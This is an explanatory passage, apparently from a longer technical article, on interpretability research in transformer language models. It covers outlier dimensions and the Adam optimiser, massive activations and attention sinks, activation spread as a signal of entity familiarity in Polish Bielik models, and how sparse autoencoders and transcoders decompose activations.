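*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) compares two training runs of the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. One used Adam, and the other used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which does not depend on the axes. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout the SGD run, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive, and it is hard to dispute for their small model. They also mention early evidence that sparse autoencoder features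 line up with the outlier dimensions.

In larger models, changing the optimiser has not been enough. Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which applies a random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's averages in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back. They combined it with "softmax-1", a change to attention. The weights an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) gives to earlier tokens normally have to sum to one. Softmax-1 lets the sum fall below one, so a head can draw on none of them. The table gives the average kurtosis across layers for two models with about 130 million parameters, both with a single normalisation scale.

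| Training | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, normal attention | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam, normal attention | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but few of those at the first token. This fits the paper's argument that the optimiser causes the outliers at ordinary tokens and that attention to the first token is a separate matter. The Llama 2 results fit less well, because OrthoAdam alone made no difference at any position and only the two changes together worked. In shorter runs with the GPT-2 model, the combination brought the kurtosis down to 3.0, but it was 381 when the normalisation step had a separate scale for each dimension.

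Park and colleagues found something similar in their 1.4-billion-parameter models. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 when they used another optimiser, Muon, for everything except the embeddings. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling its entries one by one. Excess kurtosis was still 361 when they used Muon for the embeddings too, so a model can develop outliers without Adam. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings. The resulting model was about as accurate as the one trained with Adam.

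Adam is therefore a major cause of outlier dimensions, but probably not the only one. Any part of the model or its training that treats dimensions separately may be enough to keep some of them. A few weeks before Anthropic published its study, Conjecture had suspected that Adam interacts with the normalisation layers to cause the outliers, and the later experiments fit that explanation better than Adam alone. Conjecture also found that the gradients in Pythia had much lighter tails than the activations, which suggests that the outliers build up over many training steps.

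In pooled statistics, the weight of the tails depends heavily on the model's training. Two models could predict text equally well even if the activations of one had a kurtosis of 3 and those of the other had a kurtosis of 1,800.

### Massive activations

The most extreme values occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if it is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 values in the vectors for a short text were massive. The largest were above 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. The massive values were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in the second layer and stayed almost constant until the thirtieth.

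An outlier dimension is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single large value at one token. By a standard definition, LLaMA2-7B had ten outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of these dimensions contained massive activations.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations to test their effect. When they set all four in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent and its perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts was also harmless, leaving accuracy at 69 per cent. The model depends on these values being present, but hardly uses any variation in them from one text to another. Sun and colleagues concluded that they work as constants, like the fixed bias terms in an ordinary neural network.

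Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form. One or two early blocks add the huge values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In the models they tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the start of a text. After normalisation, the huge values dominate the vector, so the vectors of quite different tokens become nearly identical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that in Qwen3-4B the affected vector keeps almost the same direction and length across inputs from different tasks.

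Such a constant vector could be useful to attention because it makes the first token easy to single out. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, heads often put the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

However, models can have attention sinks without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes several 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the standard one having values up to 3,818. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the maximum to 520, with slightly better perplexity and almost as many sinks. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each value separately reduced the maximum to 153, with more sinks than the standard model. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that ten prompts formed a sink at layer 3 of Qwen3 and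 forty at layer 7. The extreme activation appeared at layer 6 for both groups, too late to explain the sinks at layer 3.

A trained model can thus collapse without its massive activations even though training could have produced an equally good model that had none. So ablation results, including Conjecture's finding that zeroing outliers raises the prediction error, show that a particular model depends on the removed values, but not that those values held information about the text.

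### How large the extremes are in recent models

Most of this work used older models of the GPT-2 and Llama families. Chen, Tian and colleagues surveyed newer ones in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026). They ran the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens) through 27 models or training stages from eight families. Of the 24 in their main comparison, 20 met Sun and colleagues' criterion for massive activations, and 22 had their largest value in the residual stream.

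The maximum varied from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Within a family it usually rose with size, but differences between families were much greater. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model of similar total size, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, reached only 1,512. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the design causes the difference, because there were only two such pairs and the models in a pair may differ in other ways. Longer training was associated with somewhat larger values. In Ling-mini, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

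The survey measured how large the values get but did not test whether they stay in fixed dimensions, so for the newest model families, the evidence that they do comes from fewer models. It found that extreme values are still common, and that a threshold for "extreme" values in one model would be useless in another.

### What the pooled tails may be measuring

Most of the extreme values in Levinson's tails-only classifier probably came from a few fixed dimensions, at least for the GPT-2 models. This is an inference from the evidence on GPT-2, because no one seems to have published a test of it on pooled values.

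A classifier can use a dimension only if it varies with the text, and outlier dimensions do. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity have unusually high variance and correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. This might help explain why Japanese was so easy to recognise. Japanese sentences break into more tokens than English ones, so their last token tends to come later, and it is usually a different kind of full stop. A dimension that tracks position or punctuation would respond to these differences. Massive activations would be less helpful, because they are nearly constant and, in GPT-2, occur only at the first token.

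Outlier dimensions may also have distorted Levinson's other experiment, in which differences in cosine similarity between groups of sentences shrank through the layers of GPT-2-small. In the same model, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions raise the similarity of random tokens to 0.64 in the eleventh layer and 0.89 in the twelfth, which leaves less room for differences between groups. When they removed three dimensions from the last layer, the new similarities accounted for only 23 per cent of the variance in the original ones. Standardising the dimensions to the same mean and spread brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity.

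The same kind of control would work for the pooled classifier. One could find the outlier dimensions in the training sentences, delete them from every vector, and fit the densities again. If the scores fell sharply, but didn't when the same number of random dimensions were deleted, the information in the tails had come from the outlier dimensions. One could also train a linear probe on the outlier dimensions alone, keeping track of which dimension each value came from. If the probe did as well as the pooled tails, there would be no reason to pool.

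Applying one fixed random rotation to all the vectors would show how much the classifier depends on the axes in general. Anything it could still predict would come mostly from the vectors' lengths, so scaling the rotated vectors to equal length should bring it close to chance.

Scaling every pool to the same length, without rotating it, would test whether its shape matters apart from its scale, but the outlier dimensions would have to be removed first. In the example with 768 dimensions, the single value of 30 accounts for 54 per cent of the squared length. If it rose to 40 and nothing else changed, the spread of the other 767 values after dividing by the length would be 16 per cent smaller than when the outlier was 30. A classifier could then detect the change in that one dimension from any of the others, and the result would look like evidence that the information is spread throughout the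 pool.

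## Activation spread as a sign of familiarity

Levinson tried to sort sentences into 120 categories by their pooled values. A pooled statistic might be better suited to a yes-or-no question, especially if the answer affects how many neurons respond to a text and not just which ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tried this with familiarity in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The study tested whether activations measured before a model begins its answer differ between prompts about familiar and unfamiliar people and places.

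Brzezinka started from the idea that recalling a known entity should activate a few neurons strongly, while making something up should spread the activity over many. The study used neurons in the MLP blocks, which have a privileged basis, so the rotation objection to Levinson's experiments applies less strongly here.

### Two measures of concentration

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the activations of one layer's neurons at one token. Neuron i's share of the vector's squared length is

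pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The shares add up to one. Two measures describe how evenly the activity is distributed, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy S:

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Concentrated activity gives a high IPR and a low entropy. You can read 1/IPR as the effective number of active neurons.

| | (3, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.25 each |
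| IPR | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1/IPR | 1.22 | 4 |
| Entropy (natural log) | 0.33 | 1.39 |

Like any pooled statistic, both measures stay the same when the values are reordered. They also don't depend on scale, because multiplying a vector by ten leaves its shares unchanged.

For values with a mean of zero, the IPR is the kurtosis divided by the number of values, so a single extreme value can dominate it too. In the earlier example of 767 ordinary values and one value of 30, 1/IPR is 3.4, compared with about 256 without the outlier. Massive activations are nearly the same for every input, so a measure that they dominate would reveal little about the entity in the prompt. Brzezinka therefore caps activations at the 99th percentile before computing the shares. In the example, this raises 1/IPR to about 270.

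### Famous, obscure and invented names

The study used four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka collected names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real names and 42 invented names. Brzezinka asked the models in Polish who or what each name referred to and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, a few tokens after the name, to reduce the effect of unusual spellings.

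The scores are AUROCs, which give the probability that a measure ranks a random pair, such as one famous and one invented name, in the right order. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for athletes, using the better of the two spread measures at its best layer. The last column counts the famous athletes about whom a model answered correctly in all five samples.

| Model | Spread, famous v. invented | Linear probe, famous v. invented | Spread, famous v. obscure | Spread, obscure v. invented | Fully correct, of 42 |
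|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 |

For cities, writers and musicians, spread separated famous from invented names at 0.946 or better in every model.

Picking the best of many layers inflates a score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and picked the best layer and measure again, 5 per cent of the shuffles still scored above about 0.7. The scores for famous names are far above that. They still averaged 0.93 to 0.97 when Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested on the other half.

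The comparison of famous with obscure athletes is the best evidence that spread reflects familiarity, because all of those names are real. If spread reflected only familiarity, it could not distinguish obscure names from invented ones. On this comparison, the 1.5B model's score of 0.699 is no better than shuffled labels can produce, but the two largest models score above 0.8, so spread also reflects something about the invented names themselves, such as how plausible they look.

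The study reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a measure that ranked every pair backwards would also score 1. The tables therefore show that spread differs between known and unknown names, but they do not confirm Brzezinka's starting idea that known names produce more concentrated activity.

Brzezinka tried four clipping settings on the 1.5B model. Entropy at its best layer scored between 0.89 and 0.94 with all of them, and highest with a cut-off at the 99th percentile, but the best layer changed with the setting. At layer 22, which produced the 1.5B result in the table, entropy scored 0.51 with a cut-off at the 95th percentile and 0.73 with no clipping. Anyone using the method would have to choose the layer and the cut-off together.

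### Knowing a name without knowing the facts

Even in the smallest model, activation spread separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, although that model answered reliably about none of the famous ones. The zero is partly due to a strict grader (Claude Opus 4.8 with a one-line prompt), which could mark answers wrong because a length limit had cut them off. With more lenient grading, the counts still rose steeply with model size, from 6 to 16, 24 and 33 of 42. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won.

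Brzezinka then tested whether spread could separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes. In the 11B model, spread scored 0.68, while a much simpler measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, scored 0.70. A linear probe reached 0.93, but this is weak evidence because only nine athletes had wrong answers. Results for the other models were inconsistent. The data fit Brzezinka's main conclusion that spread detects familiarity and not factual reliability, though it may carry a slight signal about correctness that 42 athletes are too few to reveal.

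The study also compares spread with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning after they are grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.83 at separating famous from invented athletes, worse than spread, and 0.78 to 0.87 at detecting wrong answers. Brzezinka interprets the second result as semantic entropy succeeding where spread fails, but the study tested semantic entropy's error detection on all 126 athletes and spread's on only the 42 famous ones. Nearly any answer about an invented athlete is wrong, so a pure measure of familiarity would do well at detecting errors across all 126.

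In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why familiarity does not always indicate correctness. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked attention from the tokens that named the subject and measured how much the prediction changed. Some wrong answers depended heavily on the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it associates him with the city. Other wrong answers hardly depended on the subject.

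They then compared the lengths of the subjects' activation vectors. In Llama's middle layers, the vectors averaged about 5 per cent shorter for errors that hardly depended on the subject than for correct answers. For errors built on real associations, they were about as long as for correct answers. Length therefore reflects whether the model recalls something about the subject, even when that leads to a wrong answer. A 5 per cent difference in averages does not show that length could be used to sort individual prompts.

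Existing detectors had the same difficulty. On Llama, they scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that hardly depended on the subject and 0.48 to 0.69 on errors built on associations, so the difficulty does not come only from ignoring dimension order. It matters most for popular subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 34 per cent of answers were errors that hardly depended on the subject and 14 per cent were errors built on associations. A detector that caught only missing knowledge would miss about three in ten errors about these subjects.

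### A wider range of names

Distinguishing famous names from invented ones is an easy test. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a harder one, with 1,200 real Polish entities spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia popularity and 240 invented ones. The follow-up tested twelve models from four families. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing real from invented names in the largest model of each family.

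| | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Spread | 0.746 | 0.707 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| First-token entropy | 0.652 | 0.627 | 0.407 | 0.560 |

Some drop was likely because many of the real names are now obscure. But a classifier given only the letters of each name scored 0.786, higher than spread did in any of the four models. The classifier was trained on labelled names, while spread used labels only to choose a layer and a direction. Even so, these scores alone do not show that spread detects anything that couldn't be inferred from spelling.

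The link between spread and popularity is better evidence. In the Bielik models, the rank correlation between spread and a real entity's page views was between 0.37 and 0.43, so familiarity seems to be a matter of degree. The correlation was below 0.2 in every Gemma and Qwen model, which had less specialised training on Polish. Choosing the layer by how well it separates popular from invented names inflates these correlations a little.

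Spread could still help a system decide when to answer. Bielik-11B was wrong about 84 per cent of the entities in the test. If it answered only the questions ranked as most familiar, its error rate, averaged over every possible cut-off, would be 72 per cent when ranking by spread or first-token entropy and 70 per cent when ranking by the probe. Spread's advantage over first-token entropy was clearer on Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B.

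### Harder input and sparser vectors

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead measured concentration in the residual stream, at the last layer and last token. Their main statistic is the share of a vector's squared length that comes from its largest 5 or 10 per cent of values. For example, the largest quarter of the values in (3, 0, −1, 0) is the 3, which accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length. The vectors were more concentrated when mathematics problems were harder, when there were more answer options, and when contexts were longer or contradicted what the model had learned.

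The effect is weak for individual problems, though it is clear in averages. Across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, concentration in Qwen2.5-7B correlated with difficulty at above 0.89. Across individual problems from a larger set, the correlation was 0.13 in the 3B model and 0.27 in the 1.5B model, so difficulty accounts for about 2 and 7 per cent of the variance, respectively. At layer 8 of the 1.5B model, the correlation was slightly negative.

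Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity, and they trained small models on artificial facts to test this. In their largest model, after 2,500 training steps, the top 5 per cent of values accounted for 29.6 per cent of the squared length for facts from the training data and 30.1 per cent for the hardest new ones. The smaller models showed no clear trend. They also used concentration to choose worked examples of similar difficulty for a prompt. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 per cent of MATH-500, seven more problems than the 75.2 per cent it solved with examples chosen by Auto-CoT, an existing method.

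Here the unfamiliar input gives the more concentrated vector, which looks like the reverse of Brzezinka's starting idea. The two need not conflict, because MLP neurons in the middle of a network could behave differently from the residual stream at its end. Jin and colleagues' formula also has no clipping step, so changes in a few outlier dimensions could produce much of their effect. Either way, a researcher can't assume that high concentration means the same thing at a new layer or in a new model.

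Vector length is similarly ambiguous, since a long vector might reflect a well-known subject, a difficult step or a late layer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found longer vectors when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. Across layers, length correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of sparse-autoencoder latents linked to reasoning, while three entropy measures mostly correlated negatively with that activity. But length and latent activity both rise in late layers, which would make them correlate across layers even if they were otherwise unrelated.

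### Measures that compare vectors

The name "effective rank" refers to two different calculations. Jin and colleagues compute theirs from the shares pᵢ of a single vector, so the order of the dimensions doesn't affect the result. Brzezinka's version stacks the vectors of all the prompt's tokens into a matrix and measures how many directions they occupy. It scales the matrix's singular values (its sizes along a set of perpendicular directions) to add up to one, then raises e to the power of their entropy.

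Suppose a prompt has two tokens. If both have the vector (3, 0, −1, 0), they lie along one direction and the effective rank is 1. If the second is (0, 3, 0, −1) instead, the vectors are perpendicular and the effective rank is 2. The pooled values are the same in both cases, so effective rank uses information that pooling discards. Rotating the axes does not change the effective rank. *D-Score* (2026) similarly counts the directions that carry a substantial share of a text's activations and predicts a hallucination if there are too many.

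The extra information did not help in the Bielik models. Effective rank separated famous from invented athletes with a score of 0.94 in the 4.5B model, but only 0.67 to 0.74 in the others.

### What spread is useful for

A system can compute spread with little extra computation while the model reads the prompt, and then send unfamiliar questions to a search tool. It doesn't have to generate extra answers, run a second model or use a learned dictionary of features. Spread needs no labels for individual concepts, only some familiar and unfamiliar examples for choosing the layer, the measure, the direction and the threshold. With 84 such examples, however, Brzezinka could train a probe that worked better. Spread is therefore most useful when there are too few examples to train a probe, or as one input among several. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), for instance, feeds length, kurtosis and sparsity at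 several layers into a trained hallucination detector.

Spread cannot show which entity or concept the activations represent. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) locates single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5 that are tied to particular entities. Reversing the sign of one such neuron's activation makes the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but has little effect on its recall of facts about others. If the neurons for two entities swapped activations, the IPR and entropy would stay the same.

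Spread also doesn't give researchers a specific way to change the model's behaviour, because many different changes to a vector produce the same spread, whereas a direction specifies which change to make. In the follow-up, Brzezinka found a direction by subtracting the average activations for unfamiliar athletes from those for famous ones, and used it to steer Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's activations towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate on famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing them towards "familiar" made it answer questions about obscure and invented athletes with made-up biographies instead of refusing.

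## How sparse autoencoders split activations into features

Brzezinka's method finds one steering direction at a time, and someone has to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once, without labels. Researchers record activation vectors from a trained language model, then train the SAE, a small separate network, to rebuild each vector by adding up a few of these directions.

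### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder estimates how strongly each direction is present in an activation vector, and the decoder adds the directions back together:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

- x is the activation vector, with n values.
- f is a list of m values, one for each latent. In most SAEs m is many times larger than n.
- W_enc has one row of n weights for each latent. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the vector.
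- b_enc is an offset for each latent.
- σ is a function that sets all negative results to zero, and in some versions many positive ones too.
- W_dec has one column for each latent, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training usually keeps every column at length one.
- b_dec is a vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, so the latents only have to account for how x differs from a typical vector.
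- x̂ is the reconstruction.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used ReLU for σ and trained the SAE to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the latents' values, and λ sets how much it counts. Without a penalty, an SAE could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each dimension two latents, one for positive values and one for negative. That would only copy the dimensions. The penalty pushes the SAE towards directions that let it describe each vector with a few active latents.

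This loss has no term for concepts or for the language model's output, so researchers have to test separately whether a latent matches a concept and whether the model uses it.

### A dictionary of three directions

Suppose the activation vectors have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, the biases are zero and σ is ReLU.

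| Input | Dot products | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

When the input is twice the second direction, the SAE recovers it exactly. The other two directions have negative dot products with the input, so ReLU sets their latents to zero. When the first and second directions are both present at strength 1, the right latents are active, but at 0.5 instead of 1. The two directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each lowers the other's latent by 0.5.

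The dictionary is adequate here, because latent values of (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the input perfectly. The error comes from the encoder, which has only one step to find those values. No choice of encoder weights and biases gives the right values for all three directions alone and all three pairs. An algorithm that searched for the best combination for each vector could find them. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the language model itself cannot access. Like the encoder, an MLP block has only one linear step before its nonlinearity.

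In real SAEs, training sets the encoder and decoder weights separately. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). The latents' decoder directions were similar, but their encoder rows tilted away from one another, which made the three easier to tell apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights.

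### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. If the right value for a latent is 2, the SAE chooses the value f that minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which is f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent comes out at 1.8. Later designs avoid this by limiting how many latents are active instead of how large they are.

TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the kN largest values across a batch of N tokens, an average of k per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty is the number of active latents, known as L0. A small change in a threshold usually leaves this number the same, so the penalty provides no useful gradient and training uses an approximate one.

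The table applies these rules to invented encoder outputs for two tokens and four latents.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output before σ | 5, 3, 2, −1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1, −2 |
| ReLU | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 1, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 1, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 2.5, 1, 0.8, 1 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

BatchTopK gives token A three of the four places. This is useful if A takes more features to describe than B, but the same thing happens if A's activation vector is simply longer.

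### 512 neurons and 4,096 latents

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models without superposition by training them to activate very few neurons at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, because training favours a lower loss, and a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

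They therefore left the language model as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards. The model was a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

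One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, 98 per cent of those on which its value was above 5, and 25 per cent of those on which its value was barely above zero. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Another SAE, trained on a second model with a different random start, learned a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

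To compare latents with neurons more generally, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated both without knowing which was which. Jermyn looked at text from across each unit's range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest examples. The score, out of 14, reflected how confident and specific an interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the text and the unit's effect on the next token. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

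This is a large difference, but it rests on 162 latents and neurons scored by one rater, who helped to write the paper. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were never or almost never active. A larger automated test showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron and then used it to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50.

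### How researchers label and test latents

An SAE's latents are numbered but have no names. In the usual labelling method, researchers collect texts on which a latent is active and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. To test this description, they give a model only the description and some new text, ask it to predict where the latent will be active, and compare the predictions with the real values.

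A good score shows that the description matches when the latent is active, but not that the language model uses the latent, so researchers also change the latent and observe how the model's output changes. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the MLP activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they instead fixed a latent at a high value, the model generated text that fitted the latent's label. These tests are strong evidence because the SAE wasn't trained on the model's output.

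Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that descriptions based on activating text miss what a latent does, and they analyze its weights instead. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. Multiplying its encoder weights by the token embeddings shows which input tokens activate it. They call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria for output tokens. That share depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer, but it suggests that many latents have no simple effect on particular words.

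They then set semantic latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, 100 in each layer they tested, and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, the change was larger for the semantic latent than for a matched non-semantic one. This confirms that the weights predict real effects, at least on the text that most activates each latent.

### From one layer to open models

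*Towards Monosemanticity* left open whether SAEs would work on a large model. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on an MLP with 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion weights. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed by training SAEs on the narrower residual stream, halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. These SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

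One latent activated most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other landmarks. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others were associated with deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from these last latents, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

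Larger dictionaries had diminishing returns. A latent was counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones.

Outside researchers could not examine Claude, so much of the later work uses SAEs that companies have released for open models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered Gemma 2. The table shows three newer suites, from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

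| | Models | Activations | Latents per SAE | Target active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | Attention, MLP and residual stream; some residual layers only for 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 (1.7B) | 80 or 160 (1.7B) |

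He and colleagues also used their latents for steering. They chose latents that were active while a model refused a harmful request, then added them to the activations on other requests, which made the model more likely to refuse. They counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so their measure cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from an incidental apology.

The suites are still growing, even though some of their makers have become less committed to the method. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

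### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model. It can show that an MLP block's output contains a certain direction, but not how the block computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the MLP's input, x, and learns to predict the MLP's output:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

A transcoder can stand in for an MLP, and it limits how many latents can be active. Its encoder weights show what each latent responds to in the input, and its decoder weights show what each latent contributes to the output. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between transcoder latents in two different layers is linear, so they can trace how much one latent contributes to another without working through the MLP's nonlinearity.

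Part of what an MLP does may be linear, and a transcoder would waste latents approximating that part. A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip x, to handle it, so the latents only have to model the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to Nora Belrose. A cross-layer transcoder models the MLPs of many layers together, because a model may spread one feature over several layers.

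The 2025 paper favours transcoders for their readability, while *Gemma Scope*, which measured fidelity, had found that replacing MLPs with transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than using SAEs on the MLP output did. *Gemma Scope* notes that errors in its transcoder code, or better training methods for SAEs, might explain the gap. Both tools remain in use, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

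### What the reconstruction leaves out

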